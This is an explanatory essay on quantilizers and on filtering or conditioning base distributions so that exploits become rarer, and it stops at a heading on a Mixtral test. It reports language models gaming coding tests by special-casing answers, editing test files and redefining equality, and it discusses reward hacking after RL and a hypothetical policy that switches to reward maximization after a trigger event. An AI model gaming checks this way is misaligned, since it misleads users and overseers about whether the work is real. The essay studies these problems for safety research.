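# Filtering and Conditioning Base Distributions to Make Exploits Rarer

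## Base distributions, exploits and quantilizers

A quantilizer is a procedure for choosing among many possible outputs when the available measure of quality is imperfect. It draws candidates from a trusted source, called the base distribution, and picks at random among those that score best, instead of searching for the highest possible score. Its safety depends on the base distribution, because selection makes exploits (bad outputs with high scores) more common, and they stay fairly rare only if they were rare to begin with. Most current proposals build the base distribution from a language model, and researchers have tried several ways of making exploits rarer in it.

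A small programming problem shows how a bad output can get a high score. The task is to write a function that counts the integers between two bounds that are divisible by a number k and have as many even digits as odd ones. The programmer can see three tests. The answer should be 2 for the range 10 to 20 with k = 3, 1 for 1 to 10 with k = 1, and 0 for 5 to 5 with k = 2. One program checks each integer in the range. Another compares its inputs with those in the tests and returns the matching answer. Both pass all three tests. On the range 19 to 50 with k = 2, the first program correctly returns 6, while the second returns a fixed default value.

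*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a set of coding tasks that measures how often language models exploit tests. Zhong et al. call the trick above special-casing. The models they studied also edited the test files, redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded, and counted calls to a function so that the same input could give different answers at different times.

Running the visible tests gives a proxy score, a measurable score that only approximates what the designer wants, which here is a function that counts correctly on every input. The program with the stored answers is an exploit, meaning an output that earns a high proxy score without doing what the designer wanted. How much exploits matter depends on how often they turn up, which depends on who or what writes the programs. Candidates are drawn from the base distribution, which gives the probability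 that the writer produces each possible output. The exploit rate, ε, is the probability that a single draw is an exploit. If one draw in a thousand is an exploit on average, ε is 0.1%.

### The quantilizer

An agent that searches for the highest proxy score will tend to find exploits however rare they are, because its search doesn't take rarity into account. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It got a high score but lost every race. Few human players would steer that way, but the agent's objective didn't account for that.

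In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed the quantilizer as a remedy. It ranks the outputs of the base distribution by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and returns one of those at random, weighted by its probability under the base distribution. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the work, suggests that the base distribution could be a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform each.

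The number q sets how strongly the quantilizer selects. At q = 1 it keeps every output, so it imitates the base distribution, including its mistakes. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer over the outputs the base distribution could produce, keeping only the best-scoring one. The useful values lie in between. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, their advantage is that a designer can mark out a safe class of actions without having to trust every action in it.

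The argument relies mainly on the fact that no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Let D(a) be the probability of an output a under the base distribution. Outputs below the cut-off get probability zero. The part of the distribution above the cut-off has total probability q, so the quantilizer divides by q to make the probabilities sum to one. An output above the cut-off gets D(a)/q, and one that straddles it gets the remaining probability, which never exceeds D(a)/q. Carey (2019) states this bound as a lemma in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*. The same factor limits any set of outputs, so the total probability of all exploits after selection is at most ε/q.

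If 0.1% of programs in the base distribution are exploits (ε = 0.1%) and the quantilizer keeps the 1% with the best scores (q = 1%), then out of 100,000 programs, 100 are exploits and the quantilizer keeps 1,000. Even if all 100 exploits are among those kept, they make up 10% of them. At q = 0.1%, the quantilizer keeps only 100 programs, and all of them could be exploits.

Ten percent is an upper limit, and the actual share of exploits depends on how hard the task is. Suppose that 30% of the programs in the pile solve the counting problem properly. Then 30,000 honest programs and 100 exploits tie for the top score, and a quantilizer that breaks ties at random returns an exploit about once in 300 choices. If the task is so hard that almost no program solves it properly, few honest programs tie with the exploits, and the quantilizer returns an exploit about 10% of the time. Everitt and colleagues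 reached a similar condition from a formal model of faulty rewards, in which quantilization may help when states with high reward far outnumber the corrupt ones. Quantilization therefore gives less protection on hard tasks, which are mostly where people want strong selection.

Taylor stated her result as a bound on average cost. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an average cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. Assigning a cost of one to each exploit and zero to everything else gives the ceiling ε/q again. MIRI cautions that the method depends strongly on how one specifies the base distribution.

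Nobody can list and rank every program that a language model might write, so in practice people draw some number of outputs and return the best. The chance that a given output appears among 100 draws is at most 100 times its chance of appearing in one, so this method has the same upper bound as a quantilizer with q = 1%. It requires 100 draws for every answer. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online post on building quantilizers from language models, describes this method and argues that to the extent selection makes the system more capable than the underlying model, it also makes it more dangerous. One commenter replied that this statistical trade-off is fairly unimportant compared with a more basic problem, that the training distribution may not have been safe. The arithmetic above gives some reason to think the commenter is right, in which case most of the work is in making the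 base distribution safer.

### Where base distributions come from

Recorded human behavior is the most direct source of a base distribution. Carey used it for three simulated tasks. The experimenter played 901 runs of a game about a car between two hills, and Carey and a student volunteer recorded 3,835 runs of a hopping robot over about four hours. For video pinball, he took 380 games from an existing dataset. His theory allows the players to be imperfect, as long as the things the designer cares about but left out of the proxy score go wrong in the demonstrations by no more than a fixed amount on average. Allowing for some error seems wise, because programmers with a deadline sometimes hard-code an expected answer or switch off a failing test, and a faithful record of their work includes those programs.

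For open-ended tasks, a direct recording of people would never be large enough, so the usual substitute is a language model. In pretraining, the first stage of making one, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, and so learns roughly what people write and how often. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes training a model on human text and then prompting it with the task. But the text includes sloppy code and discussions of how to fool an automatic grader, and the model learns to predict those too. Language models also give some probability to practically every string of text, so their exploit rate can be small but not zero.

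Most models that people use have gone through further training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate chosen example answers supplied by people or another model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, and training makes answers more likely when they earn a higher reward. That reward is a proxy score, and for programming tasks it often comes from running tests. Reward hacking means finding and using exploits of the reward, during RL or after it.

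RL has no equivalent of the quantilizer's 1/q limit. If an exploit keeps earning reward, training can keep making it more likely. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a model in OpenAI's o3-mini family that learned to hack unit tests in this way while training on programming tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested two models from Alibaba's Qwen family on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. Their reward-hacking rates were 3% and 4% at the start, and 38% and 41% after SFT and then RL in a test environment that left room for hacking. Even the starting rates limit what a quantilizer can guarantee. If the base distribution's exploit rate ε is 3%, no guarantee is left once q falls to 3%.

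A developer who uses a finished commercial model as the base distribution may have an even worse starting point. According to *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), developers typically train tool-using models with RL, and outside evaluators have reported reward hacking in released models, including OpenAI's o3 and, in a preliminary evaluation, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reason for trusting the base distribution was its resemblance to ordinary human conduct, but such a model no longer approximates what people write, and its behavior reflects in part what its reward happened to favor.

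### Three ways to make exploits rarer

In the most ambitious form of training-data filtering, developers filter the pretraining text. They search it for examples they judge to be exploits, remove them, and train the model on what remains, hoping that it will rarely produce tricks it has rarely seen. This depends on finding the examples, and the variety of exploits that Zhong and colleagues recorded suggests why that is hard. A filter that looks for stored answers will miss a program that redefines equality.

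Training on curated demonstrations comes later, usually in SFT. The developers choose demonstrators, the people or models whose behavior the examples record, and train the model to imitate the answers they trust. SFT needs far less text than pretraining, so people can inspect the text more closely. But the model still has whatever it learned in pretraining when SFT begins, and the new examples cover only some of the situations it will meet.

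Conditioning changes a model's outputs without removing any data. It uses a cue, such as a prompt or a quality label that the developers attached to text during training. The most relevant cues here call up a trustworthy persona, where a persona is the kind of author or character that the model's output imitates. The prompt in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes the model as a good person who wants to accomplish the task, and presents the text that follows as that person's description of how to do it.

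Suppose 99% of the authors in the pretraining text are careful and never store answers in a program, while the other 1% are careless and do so a tenth of the time. A model that imitates the whole mix has ε = 0.1%. Now add a cue that careful authors are ten times as likely as careless ones to have in front of their work. Given the cue, only about one author in a thousand is careless, and ε falls to about 0.01%. The model can still imitate the careless authors, though, and a different cue would raise ε again. Filtering out their programs before training would, if it worked as intended, make the exploits rare under every cue.

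Zhong and colleagues show how much a cue alone can change a model's behavior. They altered the tests in their coding tasks so that no honest program could pass, and they varied the instructions. GPT-5 exploited the tests in 92% of tasks under loose instructions and in 1% under strict ones, which told it to stop and report any flawed test. These are not ordinary exploit rates, because the tasks could not be passed honestly, and an instruction to report bad tests differs from a persona. Still, the same model with the same learned parameters produced both rates. Under the same strict instructions, OpenAI's o3 exploited the tests in 33% of tasks, so the effect of a cue does not carry over reliably from one model to another.

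Conditioning can also select the wrong behavior. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that a prompt asking for a good person may produce someone who only believes he is good, since his words fit the prompt just as well. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which studies how to steer pretrained models through careful choice of context, warns that a careless user can easily get around such measures. It also leaves open which kinds of fine-tuning amount to conditioning, a question that matters for curated demonstrations. SFT on good answers might teach a model new habits, or it might mostly teach the model which of the writers it can already imitate it should imitate. In the second case, the exploits would be about as easy to recover as if only the prompt had changed.

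For any of these methods to make a quantilizer worth using, it must first make exploits rare enough. At q = 1%, keeping the ceiling on exploits at 1% of outputs requires ε = 0.01%, or one program in ten thousand, and a filter or prompt has to reduce the exploit rate to that level from wherever it started in the base distribution. Exploits must also stay rare when the model faces tasks that its clean examples did not cover, when the prompt changes, and after another round of training.

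## Theory: how rare exploits must become for quantilization to help

A filter's errors limit how far it can lower the exploit rate, because it misses some exploits and removes some honest examples that resemble them. Its recall, r, is the share of exploits it catches, and its false-positive rate, f, is the share of honest examples it removes. The exploit rate of the remaining data depends only on r, f, and the starting exploit rate ε.

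### The exploit rate after filtering

Suppose 2% of the programs in a collection are exploits, a little below the starting rates in *Countdown-Code*. Out of 100,000 programs, 2,000 are exploits and 98,000 are honest. A filter with a recall of 90% and no false positives leaves 200 exploits among 98,200 programs, a rate of about 0.2%. In general, the surviving exploits make up ε(1−r) of the original collection and the surviving honest programs make up (1−ε)(1−f), so the new exploit rate is

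ε' = ε(1−r) / [ε(1−r) + (1−ε)(1−f)].

Selection then multiplies this rate by at most 1/q, so the worst-case rate after selection is min(1, ε'/q). This occurs when the exploits outrank every honest output. The table gives the worst-case rate for the same collection, assuming no false positives.

| Recall of the filter | Exploit rate after filtering | Worst case at q = 0.1 | Worst case at q = 0.01 |
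|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 2% | 20% | 100% |
| 90% | 0.20% | 2.0% | 20% |
| 99% | 0.020% | 0.20% | 2.0% |
| 99.5% | 0.010% | 0.10% | 1.0% |

To keep exploits to 1% of outputs at q = 0.01, the filter therefore needs a recall of about 99.5%, missing only about one exploit in 200.

False positives matter much less here. They raise the exploit rate, because fewer honest programs are left to dilute the exploits. At 90% recall, a filter that also discards 10% of the honest programs leaves an exploit rate of 0.23% instead of 0.20%, and one that discards half of them leaves 0.41%. A filter that discards half the honest programs but has 99% recall leaves only 0.04%. If the exploit rate were the only concern, a developer could therefore accept many false positives in exchange for higher recall. However, losing so many honest examples may make the model less capable, which the formula ignores.

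The formula also describes the training data, and a model that copies that data imperfectly may produce exploits more or less often than they appear in it.

The actual rate is lower when honest programs tie with the exploits, as they did in the counting problem. Suppose the filter has reduced exploits to 0.2% of programs, and the quantilizer selects hard enough to return only passing programs. If 20% of programs solve the task honestly, about 1% of the returned programs are exploits. That share rises to about 17% if only 1% solve it honestly, and to two thirds if 0.1% do. To keep exploits to 1% of the returned programs, exploits must be about a hundred times rarer than honest solutions. A fixed target such as ε = 0.01% is therefore stricter than necessary for easy tasks and may be too loose for hard ones, where the quantilizer needs a much smaller q to find any solution.

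### What a lower exploit rate buys

The worst case depends only on the ratio of ε' to q. If a filter cuts the exploit rate tenfold, the quantilizer can keep a tenth as many outputs with the same worst case. Each bit of selection halves the number of outputs kept, so a tenfold smaller q is log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, of extra selection. The filter with 99.5% recall cuts the rate about 200-fold, which allows 7.6 extra bits.

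Limiting the number of bits by which a method can depart from its base distribution gives weak protection on its own. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares several ways of optimizing language models against imperfect scores. He cites a bound on how far best-of-n sampling can depart from its base distribution, measured by KL divergence, which quantifies the difference between two probability distributions. The bound is ln n − (n−1)/n nats, or about 5.2 bits for n = 100. Wahi cautions that this distance does not determine how vulnerable a method is, because a small change can concentrate probability on an exploit that is already near the base distribution.

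Best-of-100 sampling can raise an exploit from 0.2% of outputs to about 18%, the chance that at least one of the 100 draws is an exploit. An optimizer limited only by the same 5.2 bits of divergence could raise it to about 68% by using all of that divergence to make the exploit more likely and leaving the honest outputs in their old proportions. The quantilizer's guarantee is tighter because it separately limits how much each output's probability can increase.

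Prompting a model is also a kind of selection, since it restricts the model to texts that begin with the prompt. RyanCarey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, a page of brief notes, observed that one can treat language models as quantilizers whose q is the probability that a human would write the prompt, and concluded that any quantilizer guarantees are very weak. If a person would write a given prompt once in a billion texts, the bound is a billion times the original exploit rate, which is too high to be useful. A good prompt may well lower the exploit rate, but a developer would have to show that by experiment.

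### Long tasks

An agent makes many choices on a long task, and one exploit can spoil the result. Suppose the exploit rate after selection is 0.01% at each step and the steps are independent. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one exploit is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. Keeping that chance to 1% requires a rate of about 0.001% per step after selection. At q = 0.01, the exploit rate in the base distribution would then have to be one in ten million. If the rate before filtering is 2%, the filter could miss only about one exploit in 200,000.

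Selecting at every step also compounds the distortion. Each choice can make an output up to 1/q times as likely, so ten choices at q = 0.1 can make a sequence up to ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. This may partly explain why, as MIRI reports from Taylor's paper, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

A designer could instead select once among complete attempts at the task. The factor is then 1/q for the whole task, but it applies to the exploit rate per attempt, not per step. If the base distribution produces an exploit 0.01% of the time at each of 1,000 steps, 9.5% of its complete attempts contain one, and even at q = 0.1 the worst-case exploit rate is 95%.

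### Checking that exploits are rare

The obvious way to check a claimed exploit rate is to sample outputs and look for exploits. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n independent samples is (1−p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So n exploit-free samples rule out any rate above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. Certifying a rate of 0.01% takes about 30,000 exploit-free samples, or about 47,000 samples in total if one contains an exploit. Certifying the one-in-ten-million rate for the long task would take 30 million exploit-free samples.

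The judge of the samples will also miss some exploits. If it recognizes only 90% of them, the limit rises slightly, from 3/n to 3/(0.9n). The correction becomes very large if the judge is the same detector that filtered the data, because the remaining exploits are mostly ones it cannot recognize.

A developer who has already chosen a proxy score and a value of q can inspect far fewer outputs. Suppose she draws 100 outputs, keeps the highest-scoring one, and repeats this 300 times. She still needs 30,000 draws, but she has to inspect only the 300 outputs she kept. If none of them is an exploit, the exploit rate after selection is below 1% with 95% confidence. This result does not carry over to a different score, a smaller q or a different mix of tasks.

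Because measuring low exploit rates directly takes so many samples, EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, tried to estimate them with importance sampling. This method samples from an altered distribution where the rare event is common, then divides the weight of each occurrence by how much more likely the alteration made it. EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on coding problems with deliberately flawed checkers, and saved copies of the model as it learned to exploit them. To make exploits more common in the early copies, the researchers started each copy's reasoning with text from another copy they had trained to exploit, and let it continue from there.

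At the first checkpoint, importance sampling put the exploit rate at three in a billion. Direct sampling found two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, and EleutherAI gives the measured rate as 0.029%, about 100,000 times the estimate. The estimate was too low by a factor of 60 at checkpoint 6 and by a factor of 90,000 at checkpoint 15. The estimates came close to the measured rates only once exploits were common enough to count directly, and some later estimates exceeded 100%. At q = 0.01, the first estimate implies a worst-case exploit rate of 0.00003%, while the measured rate implies 2.9%.

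The method failed because it started from reasoning about how to cheat, whereas most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code. Of the 56 exploits that EleutherAI examined at checkpoint 15, 62.5% had no exploit-related words in the reasoning. By checkpoint 44, that share had fallen to 17%. The method's failure is a serious problem for certifying a base distribution made from human or pretrained behavior, where many exploits probably result from carelessness.

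The trend in the estimates was more informative, and correctly predicted which types of exploit would later exceed a rate of 10%. But the test mostly involved distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data, which EleutherAI says is much easier than the real task. EleutherAI concludes that the estimates cannot certify that a training run is unlikely to produce reward hacking.

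A sample drawn before a round of training is poor evidence about the model that comes out of it. In the same experiment, EleutherAI saw no exploits of four types at checkpoints 1, 6 and 15, with 64 attempts at each of 62 problems. Zero in about 4,000 attempts puts an upper limit of roughly 0.08% on the rate of these exploits. By checkpoint 228, the model was using them in 44% of attempts. This is an extreme case because the training data consisted of other exploits.

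### Carey's guarantee and what it requires

So far every exploit has counted the same, but Carey gives a version of the guarantee that allows some to do more damage than others. He splits true performance into an explicit reward U, which is the proxy score, and an implicit reward I, which covers everything the designer cares about but left out of U. The demonstrations are k-adequate if the average of I over the base distribution is at least −k. In other words, the demonstrators' average hidden loss, −I, is at most k.

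If the hidden loss is never negative, the 1/q limit on each output keeps the quantilizer's average hidden loss to at most k/q. Its average true performance is therefore at least its average proxy score minus k/q. If some outputs are better than their proxy score, by at most c, the guarantee weakens by a further c(1−q)/q, because the quantilizer might not select those outputs. Carey also restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy that raises the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1/q has a better guarantee.

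If every exploit costs one unit, k equals ε. When the costs differ, filtering should aim to lower k, and recall can be a misleading measure of success. Suppose exploits that cost 1 unit make up 1.9% of outputs and exploits that cost 100 units make up 0.1%, so that k is 0.019 + 0.1, or 0.119. A filter that removes all of the minor exploits and none of the severe ones has a recall of 95% but lowers k only to about 0.10, while a filter that removes only the severe exploits has a recall of 5% and lowers k to 0.019. A developer who can recognize the severe exploits should therefore filter them first.

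The proxy score also appears in the bound, so filtering can make the guarantee worse. If the filter removes the best honest solutions, the average score of the top fraction q falls, and the filter is worth using only if k/q falls by more.

None of this helps if k does not exist or nobody can estimate it. A small ε limits the average loss only if the harm from any one exploit is bounded. An exploit with a probability of one in a million and a loss of one billion adds 1,000 to k, and at q = 0.01 it adds 100,000 to the possible loss. If each exploit in an infinite series is half as likely as the one before it and twice as harmful, each adds the same amount to the average loss, so the average grows without limit and no finite k exists for the theorem to use.

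A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* similarly argued that the guarantee disappears if an action's hidden loss has no upper bound. The post's author agreed and doubted that useful bounds exist. The theorem requires a bound only on the average hidden loss. But the events that dominate this average may be too rare to appear in any sample, so I do not see how a developer could establish the bound without an independent limit on the harm.

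Such bounds are plausible for a program that runs in isolation, where the worst outcome is a wrong answer, but much less plausible for an agent that can move money or change other people's systems.

The guarantee also fails if hidden gains can be arbitrarily large, because gains can cancel losses in the average. Suppose the demonstrators choose two actions equally often, one with a hidden gain of 1,000 and the other with a hidden loss of 1,000. The average is zero, so the demonstrations are k-adequate with k = 0. If the proxy score ranks the harmful action higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always picks it and loses 1,000. Replacing 1,000 with a larger number increases the loss but leaves k at 0.

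Carey uses a construction like this to prove that when the hidden reward has no limit in either direction, exact imitation of the demonstrators is the only strategy with any guarantee. When hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or outright maximization, and quantilization does worse than at least one of them.

### Could the detector repair the proxy instead?

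A filter with 99.5% recall is a very good exploit detector, so a skeptic might ask why a developer would use it to filter the training data instead of lowering the proxy score of everything it flags.

The answer depends on how she then uses the score. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an online post, works through a similar choice for whole models. In its example, 90% of the training ideas on a list produce a misaligned AI, and a test passes 90% of aligned AIs and fails 90% of misaligned ones. A small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass. If the developer trains the model to pass the test, the chance of alignment stays at about 10% by the post's estimate, because training will mostly turn detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment. If she instead trains models in the ordinary way and discards those that fail, a model that passes has a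 50% chance of being aligned. The filter formula gives the same result, with ε = 90%, r = 90% and f = 10%.

Quantilization resembles discarding failures, since it draws from a fixed distribution and the model never adapts to the score. So the skeptic is largely right about outputs. If the quantilizer discards every draw that the detector flags, the exploit rate falls by the same formula, without retraining. But the training data only has to be filtered once, while an output check has to run on every draw. Filtering the data may also keep the model from learning the exploit at all. Doing both with the same detector adds little, because the exploits that the model learned from the filtered data will tend to be ones that the detector misses.

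Some readers have criticized the post's sharp distinction between training on a detector and selecting with one. A commenter pointed out that real training ideas are likely to succeed or fail together, so discarding failures helps less than the calculation suggests. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that some proxies for alignment belong in training and others are better held in reserve, and that what developers leave out of training determines how well they can measure alignment afterwards. For base distributions, this suggests filtering the data with one detector and checking the result with another.

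### Exploits that look honest

The exploits that survive a filter are the ones that look most like honest work, and the proxy score may also rank these highest. Suppose crude exploits make up 1.8% of outputs and convincing ones 0.2%, and the proxy score already puts the crude ones near the bottom. At q = 0.1, only the convincing exploits can reach the top tenth, so at most 2% of the selected outputs are exploits. A filter that removes all the crude exploits has 90% recall and lowers the worst case in the table above from 20% to 2%. But the actual rate could already have been 2% without the filter, so the filter may not have reduced it.

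This objection does not change the ε'/q ceiling, which already assumes that every remaining exploit outranks every honest output. But the objection does undermine the use of recall as a measure of progress. A developer should care about recall among exploits with high proxy scores, which may be far lower than overall recall.

Recall is also hard to measure, since a developer can only test the filter on exploits that somebody has recognized. If the filter catches 99.5% of the known kinds, but a tenth of all exploits are of a kind that nobody has noticed and it catches none of those, its true recall is about 90%. The worst case at q = 0.01 is then about 21%, not the 1% the developer believes. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* mentions that a few decent detectors could be as good as one very good one if they are independent. Two independent filters with 93% recall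 each would together reach 99.5%. But an exploit that gets past one filter by looking like honest work will often get past the other too, so independence is a strong assumption.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports experiments on models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. As the number of candidates N grew, selection increasingly favored candidates with overly optimistic predicted scores. One remedy was to randomize among several high-scoring candidates, much as a quantilizer does. Without selection, the models completed tasks safely 43.8% of the time. With N = 75, some settings of this softer selection raised that rate by about 8 to 9 percentage points, while very soft selection lost most of the gain. Randomizing gives some protection against a single overrated candidate, but it cannot help much if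 most of the top candidates are overrated.

### Is selection worth its cost?

Even with a clean base distribution, quantilizing a language model may not be worthwhile. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues this by comparing the two extremes. A single draw from a model of good people is about as safe and capable as a random good person, so it is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve an open problem in quantum chemistry. Keeping the best of many draws increases both capability and danger, because it favors more capable imitated characters. The post adds that 1/q draws gain only log(1/q) bits. Going from 100 draws to 200 doubles the compute for every answer and adds one bit, so a developer might do better to train a larger model for longer.

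How much those bits help depends on the task. If the model solves a problem honestly 1% of the time, 100 draws have a 63% chance of including at least one honest solution, which is useful if the proxy score can distinguish solutions from failures. If the model solves it once in a million attempts, 100 draws will almost certainly include no solution. Quantilization is most useful in between, on problems the model already solves occasionally, provided that exploits are much rarer than solutions.

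One commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that are not generative models, in cases where the training distribution is safe and the task does not need strong selection. They were never meant to make generative models safer. The commenter also suggested that developers might avoid drawing many samples per answer by training a student model on the selected outputs. The student would then produce answers of similar quality in a single draw.

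This saves computation, but the student learns the exploits along with the quality. If the base distribution has an exploit rate of 0.2% and the developer trains the student on its top 1%, up to 20% of the student's training examples are exploits. Training in stages does not help unless the developer filters again between rounds, because two rounds at q = 0.1 allow the same hundredfold increase in the exploit rate as one round at q = 0.01. Another commenter proposed a gradual version, in which the model's own outputs are added to its training data and its standard for a good result slowly rises. The post's author answered that even a continuous path could lead from an average human to a very dangerous model.

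## Theory: why a model of honest demonstrators can still produce exploits

So far the exploit rate has mostly meant the share of training examples that are exploits. But a quantilizer draws from a model trained on those examples, and the model can give exploits some probability even if no demonstrator ever wrote one. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024; published at UAI 2025) study this problem in KL-regularized RL, where an agent maximizes a flawed reward while a penalty or limit keeps its behavior close to a base model that imitates trusted people. The method is meant to keep the agent from doing anything those people wouldn't do. Cohen and colleagues argue that it fails to do this when the agent stays close to a model of the people rather than to the people themselves.

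### Close to the model, far from the demonstrators

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The divergence of A from B is the average of log(A(x)/B(x)) over outputs x drawn from A. Training a model to imitate demonstrators keeps the divergence of the demonstrators from the model small, and regularizing an agent toward the model keeps the divergence of the agent from the model small. The designer cares about the divergence of the agent from the demonstrators, which can be large even when the other two are small, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. For ordinary distances, that inequality guarantees that two points close to a third are close to each other.

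Cohen and colleagues prove this with an example about weighted coins. Suppose the demonstrators never write an exploit, the model writes one 0.5% of the time, and the agent copies the model exactly. The agent's divergence from the model is zero, and the demonstrators' divergence from the model is −ln(0.995), or about 0.005 nats. But the agent's divergence from the demonstrators is infinite, because the agent sometimes writes exploits and the demonstrators never do.

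Ordinary training puts little pressure on the model to lower an exploit rate that is already 0.5%. Cutting the rate to 0.05% would improve average training loss by only 0.0045 nats per program, but it would let a quantilizer use a q ten times smaller with the same worst case.

### What an ideal imitator cannot rule out

An imitator with limited data has to predict how the demonstrators would act in situations the data doesn't cover. A Bayesian imitator assigns a weight to every hypothesis about the demonstrators, raises the weights of those that predict well, and averages all the predictions by weight. Cohen and colleagues analyze Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction from the 1960s that no computer can run exactly. Its hypotheses are all the programs that output predictions, and each program starts with a weight of 2^(−length in bits), so every extra bit halves the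 starting weight.

One hypothesis about a group of programmers is that they always write honest programs. Another is that they write honest programs until the first task dated 2030, and from then on write whatever gets the highest test score. Both fit data from before 2030 equally well, so no amount of it changes the ratio between their weights. If describing the switch takes Δ extra bits, the second hypothesis keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. When the first task of 2030 arrives, the imitator still assigns that much probability to score-maximizing behavior.

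The proof of the paper's main theorem applies this trick to every hypothesis at once. For each program that predicts the demonstrators, there is a slightly longer program that makes the same predictions until some event E occurs and then follows a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward. Together, the longer programs hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight when E first occurs. The imitator therefore gives any later sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that this policy gives it, so the KL divergence of the policy from the imitator is at most Δ bits.

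Theorem 1 states the result for any reward function, any event that has not happened before, and any target below the highest value an ideal predictor of the environment would expect. Some policy beats the target while staying within about Δ bits of the imitator. Δ is the sum of four program lengths:

- the length of a program that recognizes the event
- the length of a program that computes the reward function, which is very short if the function only adds up rewards
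- the length of a program for a number that tells the search when it has found a good enough policy (the target value multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far)
- a constant for the code that runs the search, applies Bayes' rule and makes the switch

This sum has no term for how safely the demonstrators behaved or for how long the agent acts after the switch. The agent can also imitate its base model until something new happens, which adds no KL divergence, and then use all the divergence it is allowed.

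The theorem shows that a bad policy exists within the limit, but not that a particular agent would find it. Cohen and colleagues assume that the agent is clever enough to find it, and that near-maximal reward is a sign of trouble because an agent could get it most reliably by taking control of its own reward. In a programming task with thorough tests, the highest-scoring policy might be to write correct programs, and then the theorem's result would not be a concern.

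Total variation distance, a common alternative to KL divergence, does worse at preventing exploits because it measures how much probability has moved, regardless of how unlikely the outcome was at the start. An agent allowed to move 1% of its probability could put that 1% on the best-scoring exploit, even if a perfect model of the demonstrators gave the exploit no probability. A KL limit rules this out, and so does the quantilizer's 1/q cap.

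### Why more clean data helps so slowly

More demonstrations would help if they made every new event complicated to describe, since Δ includes K(E), the length of the shortest program that recognizes the event E. But Proposition 2 in the same paper shows that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly over time than any computable function that tends to infinity, even one as slow as the logarithm of the logarithm.

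The proof uses reaching time step T as its event. This is always unprecedented when it happens, and it is about as hard to describe as the number T. Most large numbers take many digits to write down, but some, such as ten to the power of a hundred, take only a few words. However many steps the imitator has observed, a step with a short description is still to come. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

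The proposition sets no limit on how long the wait will be. An agent that works for a week may never reach the next simple milestone, although it can encounter other kinds of novelty, such as a new programming language. The practical question is how often simple new events occur while the agent is in use. A developer could make them less frequent by restricting the agent to tasks like those in the training data, but developers would least need an agent for tasks that people have already demonstrated many times.

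### From KL divergence to q

Cohen and colleagues mention quantilization as a closely related approach but do not apply their theorem to it. The application below is an inference from their proof.

A quantilizer makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as its base distribution does, so its KL divergence from that distribution is at most log₂(1/q) bits. Suppose the imitator gives a bad policy a weight of 2^−Δ and the quantilizer selects once among complete attempts at the task. The quantilizer then follows the bad policy with probability at most 2^−Δ/q. This bound is uninformative once q falls to about 2^−Δ, which is about one in a million for Δ = 20.

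The last column of this table shows how often an agent could follow the same policy if its only constraint were an equal KL divergence.

| q | Maximum KL divergence | Bad policy, quantilizer | Bad policy, agent with only the KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 bits | 0.001% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 6.6 bits | 0.01% | 38% |
| 0.001 | 10.0 bits | 0.1% | 55% |
| 0.0001 | 13.3 bits | 1% | 71% |
| 0.000001 | 19.9 bits | 95% | over 99% |

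The theorem is therefore a much bigger problem for KL-regularized RL than for a quantilizer that selects once. At q = 0.01, a bad policy with a weight of one in a million leaves the quantilizer's ceiling far below 1%. Only a bad policy with a weight above 0.01% (Δ below about 13) would break a 1% target.

A quantilizer that selects at every step loses this advantage, because the factors of 1/q multiply. At q = 0.01, three choices are enough to bring out the bad policy when Δ = 20. After that, little further selection may be needed, because the recent actions lead the imitator to give more weight to the hypothesis that the demonstrators now behave this way, and it begins to predict more of the same.

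Much depends on the size of Δ, but the theorem gives only an upper bound on it. Cohen and colleagues call the constant for the search code small, but even 100 bytes of code is 800 bits, and a weight of 2^−800 is negligible for any quantilizer that selects once. A quantilizer that selected at every step with q = 0.01 could offset that factor in about 120 steps, well within the length of a long task. A real model might give a simple bad behavior far more weight than the bound requires, or far less, and the only way to find out is to measure it.

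### The test with Mixtral

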